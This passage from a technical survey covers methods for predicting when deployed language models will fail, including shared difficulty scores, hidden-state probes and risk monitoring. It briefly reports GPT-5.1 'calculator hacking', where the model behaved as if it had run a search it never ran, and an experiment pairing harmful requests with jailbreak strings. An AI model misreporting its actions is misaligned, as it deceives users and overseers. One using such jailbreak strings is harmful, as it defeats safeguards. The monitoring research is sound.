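| Predictor that reads the whole run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 |

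A single number per issue, based only on other models' results, predicts these seven models' failures with an AUROC of 0.924. Adding the identity of the model that made the run raises the AUROC only to 0.929. Also adding the predictor's own score makes no measurable difference in any of 18 versions of the experiment.

The overall AUROC barely measures differences between models because 99.66% of the pairs compare runs on different issues. When one run fails and another succeeds on the same issue, the models' general ability predicts which one failed better than the text of the runs does. The predictors were partly detecting ability too. They ranked these pairs correctly 68% to 69% of the time when the generally weaker model failed, but only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when the stronger model failed.

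The difficulty score is useful for analysis, but an operator can't compute it for a user's new request because no other models have attempted that request. Its high AUROC also depends a lot on issues at the extremes of difficulty. All seven models failed on 64 of the issues, and these account for 45% of all failures. The grading may cause some of these shared failures. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, note that tests in such benchmarks often check for things that the problem statement doesn't mention. Such a test can fail every model's solution, whatever the models are good at.

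### Do models have weaknesses of their own?

The coding models seem at first to have different strengths. The best one solved 76.8% of the issues, while 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven. When only one of two models solved an issue, it was the generally weaker one in 24.6% of cases.

Chance can produce the same pattern. If one model solves every issue with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, at least one of them succeeds 88% of the time, even though the first is the better choice for every issue. Running the first model twice would raise this to 91%. Shi and Assunção simulated outcomes with the Rasch model and a related model, using realistic abilities and difficulties but ranking the models the same way on every issue. The real figures were never significantly higher than the simulated ones.

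Repeated runs provide a better test, because a real weakness should show up again. Shi and Assunção split the older data on repeated runs of two Llama models into halves and used one half to find issues on which the generally weaker model did better. In the other half, 44% of these exceptions recurred, compared with 19% expected by chance. So models do have some weaknesses of their own, but the recurring ones affected only about 15 of the 522 issues. The specific pairing of model and issue accounted for 4.6% of the variation in outcomes, far less than issue difficulty did.

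These results favour shared predictors for coding, but the two Llama models come from one developer and may have more in common than models from different companies. Shi and Assunção also haven't measured how much specialization their simulations could detect, so the lack of a significant difference among the seven newer models doesn't rule out specialization.

A shared predictor may work less well for factual questions, because the facts a model has stored depend on its training data. In Kazei's experiments, a probe's lead over text-based predictors differed widely between small models on the same questions. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a result from coding shouldn't be assumed to hold for factual questions.

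### Estimating difficulty before any run

A shared predictor for new prompts has to estimate their difficulty without any model's results on them. For coding agents, Ge and colleagues first fit the Rasch model to published results, which gives every known task a difficulty, and then fit a linear formula that predicts those difficulties from features of the tasks. For a new task, the formula estimates the difficulty, and the Rasch model uses that estimate and the agent's known ability to predict the agent's chance of success.

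The features come from an embedding of the task or from a language model that grades the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires. The approach resembles the demand scales described earlier, but it uses one formula for all the agents.

Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions). This lets them combine results from different leaderboards, where the same model often appears with different scaffolds.

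The table shows the AUROC on new tasks from four benchmarks, using the graded criteria. For every task, the simple baseline predicts each agent's average success rate. The last row shows the Rasch model's AUROC when its difficulties come from agents' actual results on those same tasks.

| Information about the task | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
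| None (simple baseline) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Statement, code, tests and solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Agents' actual results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

These figures are higher than they would be for a single model because they pool runs by strong and weak agents. The baseline reaches about 0.7 just by ranking the agents, but it would score 0.5 for any one agent. Comparing rows is therefore more useful than reading each figure alone. With the problem statement alone, the gain over the baseline is between 0.06 and 0.07 on three benchmarks and zero on GSO, a set of tasks about making programs faster.

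The best predictions use the reference solution and the tests, which a benchmark designer has but an operator handling a user's request does not. The operator could supply the existing code. The large gap between the last row and the others suggests that sharing one predictor across models isn't the main obstacle for coding tasks. A single difficulty value per task describes the results well once it is known, but nobody can yet estimate it accurately from the task's text.

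The estimates are rougher on new benchmarks. When trained on the other three benchmarks, a predictor using the graded criteria had an AUROC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for a simple baseline. Ge and colleagues recommend treating these predictions as a coarse first estimate.

The method can make predictions for a new combination of a known model and a known scaffold without testing that combination. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for such combinations was 0.930, close to the 0.949 from a Rasch model fitted to data that included their results. The method can't make predictions for a model missing from the data, because that model has no ability score yet.

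However, estimating ability takes few tasks. In a trial with 30 new combinations, running about ten randomly chosen tasks gave as good an estimate as the method's initial guess. After roughly 40 tasks, how the tasks were chosen and whether there was an initial guess made little difference. Ge and colleagues report that running an average agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs \$350 to \$500, so 40 tasks would cost about \$28 to \$40.

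### Describing a model by its answers to 100 prompts

A single ability score can't describe a model that is good at arithmetic and poor at law. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2024) instead describe each model by its grades on about 100 reference prompts. They train one assessor on many earlier models. It uses a prompt's features and a model's reference grades to estimate the chance that the model answers the prompt correctly. A new model only has to answer the reference prompts before the assessor can make predictions about it.

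The similarities between the new prompt and each reference prompt were most often the best features. With these, the assessor can learn that if a model failed a reference question about contract law, it will probably fail a similar one. The assessor can therefore rank prompts differently for different models, which the Rasch model can't do.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the idea on two collections. One had 37,529 reasoning questions with answers from 14 OpenAI models. They trained the assessor on eight older models, used two more to choose its settings, and tested it on four versions of GPT-4. The other had 4,285 questions and 30 models from several companies. They held back Claude and Llama models for the test.

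When the test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions, the shared assessor was only slightly worse than assessors trained on thousands of grades from each test model. In almost every case, it also did at least as well as two simpler approaches, one that learned from all the earlier results while ignoring differences between models and one that used only the new model's own 100 grades. Choosing the reference prompts at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

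No method was consistently best on new kinds of questions. In some tests, one or both of the simpler approaches beat the shared assessor, which had probably fitted patterns that held only for the training questions. The model-specific assessors often did poorly too, so sharing one assessor across models wasn't the only cause of the poor results.

Later work suggests that the features are part of the problem, since the demand ratings in *General Scales* held up much better on new benchmarks than averaged word embeddings did. A natural next step would be to combine such ratings with a model's grades on reference prompts, particularly because the 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old.

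### Comparing attention maps across models

Sharing a predictor that uses a model's internals is harder. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) confirm in *LEMON* that ordinary probes transfer badly. They trained a hidden-state probe on five models and applied it to a sixth, padding the shorter hidden states with zeros to equalize their lengths. The average AUROC over six models and three tasks was 0.514. This rules out only the simplest form of transfer. They also cite research in which a linear transformation relates one model's hidden states to another's, but they did not test a probe adjusted in that way.

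LEMON uses attention maps instead. When a layer recomputes a token's hidden state, it draws on that token and earlier ones, giving each a weight between 0 and 1. A layer does this several times in parallel, in components called heads. The attention map contains the weights for every pair of tokens in every head and layer. Unlike the numbers in hidden states, these weights have the same meaning in every model.

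Even when two models have the same number of layers and heads, their heads don't match, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A developer could swap two heads, along with the weights that process their output, and the layer would compute the same thing. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers with 32 heads each. For every head, they calculated an attention measure meant to detect unsupported claims, using the same token. The correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04.

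LEMON is a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the attention heads. It treats tokens as points in a graph and the attention between them as connections, and it also uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. On unseen models, the best version of LEMON had an average AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.587 for a similar network without this built-in property and 0.598 for the strongest of the other methods, which used only token probabilities.

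But these figures are for detecting unsupported claims while the model writes its answer. LEMON updates its score as the answer grows, so the result doesn't count as prediction before a run.

In another experiment, Bar-Shalom and colleagues took 3,000 harmful requests and added a string of characters designed to make models comply. Using only the prompt, LEMON predicted before the first token of the response whether the model would give real help with the request. On models it had not seen in training, its AUROC averaged 0.650 and ranged from 0.550 to 0.751. A simple measure of the last token's attention to the instructions scored 0.585, and the transferred hidden-state probe scored 0.472.

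The experiment shows that some of the information that predicts a failure before a model answers can transfer to other models. However, the failure it tested was a harmful response, not a wrong answer, and all six models are open, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Applying LEMON to a new model requires no labels, but it requires the model's attention maps, which a customer of a closed model can't get.

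### What sharing saves and what it misses

A shared predictor saves labels only after someone has collected results from enough earlier models. Suppose an assessor for one model needs 3,000 graded answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that on their larger collection, assessors trained on 3,000 answers were usually not much worse than those trained on all of the roughly 20,000 available. If a shared assessor needs 3,000 answers from each of ten earlier models and 100 from each new one, the total for $M$ new models is

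$$30{,}000 + 100M \quad\text{compared with}\quad 3{,}000M$$

for separate assessors. Sharing takes fewer answers from the eleventh new model onward. If the earlier results are already public, it takes fewer from the first. It is also quicker, since an operator can grade 100 answers on the day a model comes out.

An operator who can read hidden states has less to gain from a shared predictor. The difference-of-means probe described earlier needed only about 160 graded trivia questions, so describing a model by 100 reference prompts would save about 60 answers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also found only a small advantage when they adapted LEMON to a new model. With ten labeled examples, it beat a simple attention-based classifier trained on the same examples by 0.022 AUROC. With more examples, the two did about equally well.

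The main advantage of a model-specific predictor is that it can learn failures that other models don't share. These failures may be rare. In the repeated coding runs, the generally weaker model consistently did better on about 3% of the issues. Errors on 3% of prompts barely change an AUROC, but they matter to an operator who tolerates an error rate of only 1%. A shared difficulty score would also rate these prompts as likely to succeed, since other models solve them.

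An operator can use a shared score to rank prompts for a new model from the start, then add a small correction for that model after collecting enough of its failures. The correction only has to account for where the model's failures differ from those of other models, so it should need fewer labels than a full predictor, though how many fewer depends on how unusual the model is.

### After an update or fine-tuning

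A model-specific predictor may still have to serve a second model, because developers keep updating their models. An update can make a probe less accurate by changing the hidden states it takes as input. It can also change which prompts the model fails on, which can make both probes and assessors less accurate.

There is encouraging evidence that a probe trained on one model's hidden states can also work on other models made from the same base. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A base model has only learned to continue text. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models made from the same base: the developer's chat version and a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. The AUROC changed by between −0.011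 and +0.027 on the original set of prompts, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on an independent set.

The probes still worked well even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a turn of angle $\theta$ multiplies the distance between the curves by $\cos\theta$. At 30 degrees, 87% of the distance remains, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the distance, somewhat more than expected from the angles.

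Thresholds were less stable than rankings. At their default threshold on the base models, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, an increase that the AUROC alone would not have shown.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports similar transfer for probes that tell true statements from false ones. On four sets of statements, a probe trained on the base version of Mistral 7B and applied to the chat version was at most 0.16 percentage points less accurate than a probe trained on the chat version itself. On two of the sets, it was more accurate.

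Probes for failure may transfer less well, because they usually read the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their later versions, using probes that detect who wrote a text. The probes transferred with little loss when they read the tokens of the text itself, but only partly when they read the position where the answer forms. At that position, they hardly transferred at all for one small Gemma model on one set of texts.

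A more basic difficulty is that these studies all concern properties of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is false. Updating the model doesn't change those properties, but it can change which questions the model fails. Suppose a predictor identifies exactly which 200 of 1,000 prompts a model fails on, and an update then fixes 100 of those failures and introduces 20 new ones. Half of the flagged prompts now get correct answers, the predictor misses all 20 new failures, and its AUROC drops from 1 to 0.86 even though its scores haven't changed.

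A probe trained on a base model can become less accurate after further training, even if the model's hidden states barely change. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos found that models trained further by reinforcement learning alone (rewarding good answers) had almost the same hidden states for each prompt as their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. If such training teaches a model to solve more problems, the old probe will still give nearly the same scores and keep flagging problems that the model can now solve.

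## What each choice means for monitoring a deployed model

A service built on a language model can act on a predicted failure at several points between receiving a prompt and returning an answer. Acting earlier saves more computation but leaves the predictor with less information.

### Where a predictor can act

An assessor, a novelty filter or a shared difficulty score can flag a prompt before the target model runs. Probes, surprisal and the gradient score need some or all of the prefill first. A check on the finished answer saves no computation, but it can keep a wrong answer from reaching the user.

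The table shows how much computing time a service saves by rejecting 10,000 prompts. It assumes 0.2 seconds of prefill and 10 seconds of generation for short questions with long answers, and 5 seconds of prefill and 0.2 seconds of generation for long documents with short answers.

| Point of rejection | Short questions, long answers | Long documents, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the target model starts | 28.3 hours | 14.4 hours |
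| After prefill | 27.8 hours | 33 minutes |
| After the answer | None | None |

The predictor has to run on every prompt, including those the service accepts. An assessor that takes a tenth of a second per prompt uses 2.8 hours on 100,000 prompts. That is more than the extra half hour it saves compared with a probe on short questions, but far less than the almost 14 extra hours it saves on long documents, where it is worth running.

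A monitor can also run while the model writes, but then its alarm has to come early enough to act on. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. A rule that fires only at the length limit has an almost perfect AUROC, but by then the model has already generated the whole response. On two of the three open models, probes usually raised their first alarm before the loop began, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. On the third, most alarms came after the loop had started. AUROC was nearly the same for probes that warned early and probes that warned late.

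### What a flag is worth when failures are rare

Suppose a service handles 100,000 prompts, the target model fails on 5% of them, and a predictor flags the 10% it rates riskiest. Random flagging would catch 500 of the 5,000 failures. A predictor that catches three times as many would catch 1,500 and miss 3,500. The model would have answered the other 8,500 flagged prompts correctly. Among the 90,000 unflagged prompts, the failure rate would fall only from 5% to 3.9%.

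The number of false alarms depends heavily on how often the model fails. The table keeps everything else the same:

| Failure rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7,500 | 17,500 | 2,500 | 75% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 3,500 | 8,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 300 | 700 | 9,700 | 3% |

This is why tests with many failures can give better results than an operator should expect in service. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences. They then trained probes to predict whether a model would still answer correctly. The probes read the hidden state after the first layer, so a service could reject a prompt before running most of the prefill. Across five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the probes' average AUROC was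 0.78.

Flagging the riskiest 10% of these prompts caught 16.4% to 33.4% of the failures, compared with the 10% expected from random flagging. Between 57.6% and 76.6% of the flagged prompts were failures, so the models failed on somewhere between 17% and 47% of all the prompts. If the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, 74% of the flags from a predictor with an AUROC of 0.78 are correct when 30% of prompts fail, but only 19% are correct when 5% fail.

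Part of the probes' success may also come from detecting how badly a prompt is damaged. The test mixed light and heavy damage, and models fail more often on heavily damaged prompts. In a separate analysis, Garg and Beck avoided this problem by training predictors within each level of damage, but their triage results combine the levels. A text classifier that counts garbled words might therefore do nearly as well on such prompts.

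*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how many errors a probe would catch if people could review only some of a model's answers. The models had 8 or 9 billion parameters and answered calculation questions about company filings, getting 30% to 40% wrong. The table gives the share of wrong answers that reviewers would find by checking the 20% of answers each method ranks as riskiest. An error counts as confident if the model gave the same wrong answer in all eight additional attempts.

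| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors: asking the model if its answer is true | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| All errors: probe before the answer | 38% | 33% | 39% |
| All errors: probe over the whole answer | 45% | 38% | 44% |
| Confident errors: asking the model if its answer is true | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| Confident errors: probe before the answer | 38% | 30% | 34% |
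| Confident errors: probe over the whole answer | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Waiting for the answer raises the share of errors caught by five to seven percentage points overall, but by almost nothing for confident errors. If reviewers will read the answers anyway, the operator may as well use the probe that covers the whole answer, since it adds almost no computation. If flagged prompts go to another model, the earlier probe catches somewhat fewer errors, but the first model doesn't have to generate answers to those prompts. With either probe, more than half of all errors are in answers that nobody reviews.

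### Refuse, send to another model, or ask a person

An operator can choose a response by comparing expected losses. Let $q$ be the probability that the target model fails on a prompt, $c$ the loss from a wrong answer, and $v$ the loss from giving no answer. A person who always answers correctly costs $r$. Another model fails on the same prompt with probability $q'$ and costs $k$ more to run. The last column uses $q = 0.15$, the average for flagged prompts when 5% of all prompts fail, with $q' = 0.08$, $c = 100$, $v = 12$, $r = 20$ and $k = 1$.

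| Response | Expected loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Let the target model answer | $qc$ | 15 |
| Refuse | $v$ | 12 |
| Send to another model | $q'c + k$ | 9 |
| Ask a person | $r$ | 20 |

The other model is the best choice here, but if it failed on 12% of these prompts, its expected loss would be 13 and refusing would be better. $q$ must exceed 20% before asking a person is better than letting the target model answer. Some flagged prompts will be above that level and others below it, so an operator choosing prompt by prompt needs calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking.

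Sending prompts to another model can also lose correct answers. Of the 10,000 flagged prompts, the target model would have answered 8,500 correctly. If the other model answers half of the 1,500 failures and 95% of the 8,500 correctly, the service gains 750 correct answers and loses 425. If it gets only 90% of the 8,500 right, the service loses 850, for a net loss of 100. An operator should therefore test the other model on flagged prompts rather than rely on its average score. This matters most when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, as the coding agents in the previous section did.

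For damaged prompts, the service can ask the user for a cleaner version, as Garg and Beck suggest. This takes little effort if the prompt came from a scanned page or a speech transcript and the user can correct it quickly. It doesn't help if the wording is clear and the model lacks the necessary fact.

### When an accurate predictor makes an agent worse

Interrupting an agent during a task can also make it fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the critic estimated the risk of failure at above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

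On HotPotQA, these interventions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38% when the software undid actions. This 26-point fall is the paper's headline result. With warnings, the rate fell to about 35%. On GAIA, whose tasks require web searches and other tools, the same agent lost at least 30 points, though the test had only 30 tasks. Two other agents lost much less. In the best setting on HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B's success rate fell by about 2 points and GLM-4.7's did not change.

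Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate without intervention. Let $g$ be the share of its failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of its successes that intervention turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

$$pg - (1-p)d$$

so intervention helps only if $p > d/(g+d)$. In a service where the agent fails on 5% of tasks, $d$ must be less than one nineteenth of $g$. An intervention that repairs half of the failures can therefore spoil at most 2.6% of the successes.

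An agent that usually fails has more to gain from intervention. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 5.8% of tasks without intervention and 8.6% with warnings. A trial on 50 tasks had correctly predicted an improvement, because its estimate of $p$ (89%) was above the 82% threshold given by its estimates of $g$ (12%) and $d$ (56%). The estimate of $d$ is rough because an agent that succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks has only about five successes per run that an intervention could disrupt.

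Vasudev and colleagues found that nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that were already on track to succeed. The critic did little better than chance at choosing when to intervene. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 51% of tasks with the critic, 49% with random interventions at the same rate and 57% with no interventions. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by just 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents, while running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11. Both ranges are upper limits because they assume perfect choices.

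These interventions interrupt work that is already under way. A service that acts before the run avoids this, but it should still compare results with and without the action on a sample of tasks, because AUROC doesn't measure what happens after a flag.

### Who has the access a predictor needs

Customers of a closed model usually can't read its hidden states. Wang lists two methods from his comparison that they can still use, which are checking the probabilities of the answer's tokens and asking the model whether its answer is true. Both need a finished answer, so a customer who wants to predict a failure before the model answers mostly has to rely on the prompt's text or on a smaller open model as a stand-in.

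An interface may return token probabilities only for the tokens the model generates, which is not enough to compute surprisal. Before building a monitor, the customer should check which tokens the interface covers for the exact model in use, how long the provider will keep that version available, and whether the terms allow the customer to train a predictor on the model's answers. A provider can set different terms for each model, so switching models may rule out a method that worked before.

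Running a model on one's own device does not guarantee access either. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) studied the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers. The model runs on the user's device, but the interface does not reveal its internal probabilities. Developers can ask the model how confident it is, but its stated confidence averaged almost 99% and had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than guessing. A classifier using 15 visible features of an answer, such as length and hedging, reached only 0.55.

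Asking the same question five times and comparing the answers worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics. Withholding answers that disagreed reduced the share of false-premise questions that received a confident invented answer from 75% to 3%. This method needs several full answers to each question, so it loses the efficiency of predicting failures in advance. It can also miss the confident errors in Wang's study, where all the attempts agreed on a wrong answer.

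An outside auditor may lack the service's prompts as well as the model's internals. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's models would produce disallowed content or engage in misconduct such as deceiving users. They did not count ordinary wrong answers. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, while those from a public collection of older conversations were off by 2.44. Public prompts can therefore give a rough idea of failure rates, but an auditor who trains an assessor on them should expect a weaker fit to the real traffic.

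### Labels and guarantees when the traffic changes

A predictor trained on past grades can become less accurate when the questions change, even if the target model stays the same. In Wang's study, probes trained on one set of financial questions lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC on another. They then typically did worse than signals from the model's own output, such as token probabilities. A predictor trained for one finance product may therefore not work well for another.

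Traffic can also change within a single product. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The rate of the typical type of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its models' instructions during this period, so users' prompts may not explain all the variation. In either case, if an operator trains a predictor once and never updates it, its training labels will gradually become less representative of the current service.

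#### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses graded prompts to choose a threshold with a stated error rate. Suppose an operator wants to catch at least 90% of failures and has 99 graded failures that the predictor did not use in training. The operator sorts the risk scores of these failures from lowest to highest and flags every new prompt that scores at least as high as the tenth score. If the next failure comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest and not being flagged.

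This holds however poor the predictor is, but a useless predictor would have to flag about 90% of all prompts to catch 90% of failures. De Negri and colleagues instead limit the share of successes that may raise an alarm. A limit of 5% would allow 4,750 false alarms in the example of 100,000 prompts, but it does not guarantee how many failures are caught.

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) use calibration to decide when a probe can replace a model's written reasoning. Their probe reads the last prompt token's hidden state at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and predicts which answer the model will choose. They use separate validation prompts to find the lowest confidence level above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions are right. If the probe's confidence on a new prompt reaches that level, the service returns the predicted answer without generating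 any text. Otherwise, the model reasons as usual.

On 27 sets of classification questions, the method cut the computation needed to run the model by an average of 65%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points. The method can also warn of some failures, such as an unwanted refusal or an answer in the wrong format. A program can recognise many of these from the text, so labelling them takes little work. But the probes could not predict whether the model would choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, so the method does not cover ordinary errors.

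The rule Ashok and May use does not support their claim that the error rate is provably guaranteed. The standard conformal theorem covers all prompts together, so accuracy could still fall below 90% on the prompts where the probe is confident. Choosing the lowest threshold that works on the validation prompts also favours thresholds that passed by luck. In a test on whether the model would follow a required data format, accuracy among confident predictions was as low as 84%. An operator who needs a firm limit on the error rate can fix the threshold first and then test it on fresh graded prompts, as in the earlier calculation with 59 correct answers.

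Even the standard guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration prompts and the new ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new type of prompt breaks this condition. Suppose the threshold catches 90% of familiar failures but only 40% of failures on the new type, and the latter grow to half of all failures. The monitor then catches 65% of failures, although its threshold and stated guarantee haven't changed.

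Ashok and May also tested probes on datasets that weren't used to train or calibrate them. The average saving was 81%, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3%. This test covered fewer tasks than the main one, so the two savings aren't directly comparable. But the probes were still confident enough on unfamiliar prompts to skip most of the reasoning, so high confidence isn't evidence that the calibration still holds.

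#### Tracking the failure rate with a few new grades

To find out whether failures have become more common, an operator has to grade some current answers. Prediction-powered risk monitoring reduces the number needed by combining them with automatic predictions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, start from an estimate that, in its simplest form, is

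$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\ell_i - \tilde\ell_i\bigr)$$

The grade $\ell$ is 1 if an answer is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde\ell$ is the automatic prediction of that grade. The first average covers $N$ ungraded answers, and the second uses $n$ graded answers to correct for the predictions' average error.

Suppose an automatic judge marks 8% of 10,000 ungraded answers as failures. On 200 other answers, the judge marks 20 as failures (10%), while people mark 14 (7%). The judge's rate on those 200 is three points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 8 − 3 = 5%. If the judge's 20 failures include all 14 real ones, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. With the 200 human grades alone, it would be 1.8 points.

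The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the graded answers are a random sample of current traffic. An assessor or probe could therefore supply the predictions, although Zhang and colleagues tested models that label the answers instead. Better predictions make the estimate more precise, but poor ones can make it less precise than an estimate from the grades alone. The full method limits this loss of precision by adjusting the weight of the predictions as grades come in.

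The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average failure rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within a set limit, however the traffic changes. They set this limit at 25% in most experiments, which may be too high if an alarm leads to expensive retraining.

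In one test, a small question-answering model received harder prompts from step 200 onward. Each step supplied one graded answer and 15 ungraded ones. The average failure rate crossed the tolerated level at step 280. The method raised the alarm at about step 500 when it used both kinds of answer, and at step 530 when it used only the graded ones. Using the ungraded answers therefore reduced the number of grades needed after the crossing by about 30, from 250. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450.

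Averaging over the whole deployment also delays the alarm. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time for 1,000 steps and 15% after that, and the tolerated rate is 7%. The average doesn't pass 7% until 250 steps after the change, even if the operator knows every grade. Restarting the average at regular intervals would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

If a service rejects flagged prompts before the model answers them, it gets grades only for prompts that the predictor rated as safe, so the operator can't tell how many flags are false alarms. The operator can estimate this number by letting the model answer a small random share of the flagged prompts and having people grade the answers before any user sees them. The operator can also use these grades to retrain the predictor.

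### When the provider changes the model

An operator who runs an open model decides when to update it and can retrain the predictor first, but a customer of a closed model may not know that an update has happened. An assessor gives no warning of the update, because its scores for the same prompts don't change.

Updates can also introduce failures that no earlier label covers. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They also found that the rates of 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The other nine changed less, so an old predictor may remain useful for some failures and not for others.

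A developer can test for such changes before release. Williams and colleagues took recent conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the replies automatically. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. An exception was calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, which they forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the test and live environments. An operator can use the same procedure before switching models, and it also produces new labels for the predictor.

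Failures this rare are also hard to catch one by one. If 35 in every 100,000 prompts cause a failure, a predictor that flags 10% of prompts and does three times better than chance would find about ten failures among its 10,000 flags. Forecasting the overall failure rate and fixing the cause is a better use of effort than reviewing individual prompts.

Customers can watch for an unannounced update by sending the same graded prompts at regular intervals. Some grades will change between runs even without an update, because sampling is random. If 20 of 500 grades normally change, the standard deviation is about 4, so 40 changes in one week would be strong evidence that something is different. The customer should then stop relying on the old threshold and grade a new sample. The tests on related models in the previous section showed that a predictor can still rank prompts well when its threshold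 no longer works.

### Which method suits which situation

The table combines these constraints with the accuracy and labelling needs from earlier sections. Most of the evidence for probes comes from open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, so for larger models the table's suggestions are starting points for a trial.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
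| Closed model, text-only interface, steady type of prompt | An assessor on the prompt's text | Often thousands of graded answers, and new ones after an update |
| Closed model released today, with results available for earlier models | A shared assessor plus about 100 graded reference prompts | Weaker on new kinds of prompts |
| Closed model, and users can wait | Several answers to each prompt, with disagreements sent to a person | Several times the cost, and repeated errors go unnoticed |
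| Interface that returns probabilities for the prompt's tokens | Surprisal measures, with some grades to check their direction | Often weak, and the direction can differ between tasks |
| Open model on the operator's own machines, steady task | A probe on the prompt's hidden states | Sometimes only a few hundred graded answers, but for each task and model |
| Long documents with short answers | An assessor that takes little computation | A probe saves little because prefill is most of the work |
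| People already review some answers | A probe over the whole answer | Most errors may remain among the unreviewed answers |
| Test planning before any prompts exist | Angles between concepts in the model's hidden states | Weak for single prompts, and needs the hidden states |
| Traffic that changes often | Any suitable predictor, plus risk monitoring on a random graded sample | Continuous grading, and a delay before the alarm |
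| Agents that work through many steps | A trial of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention | Interruptions can spoil runs that would have succeeded |
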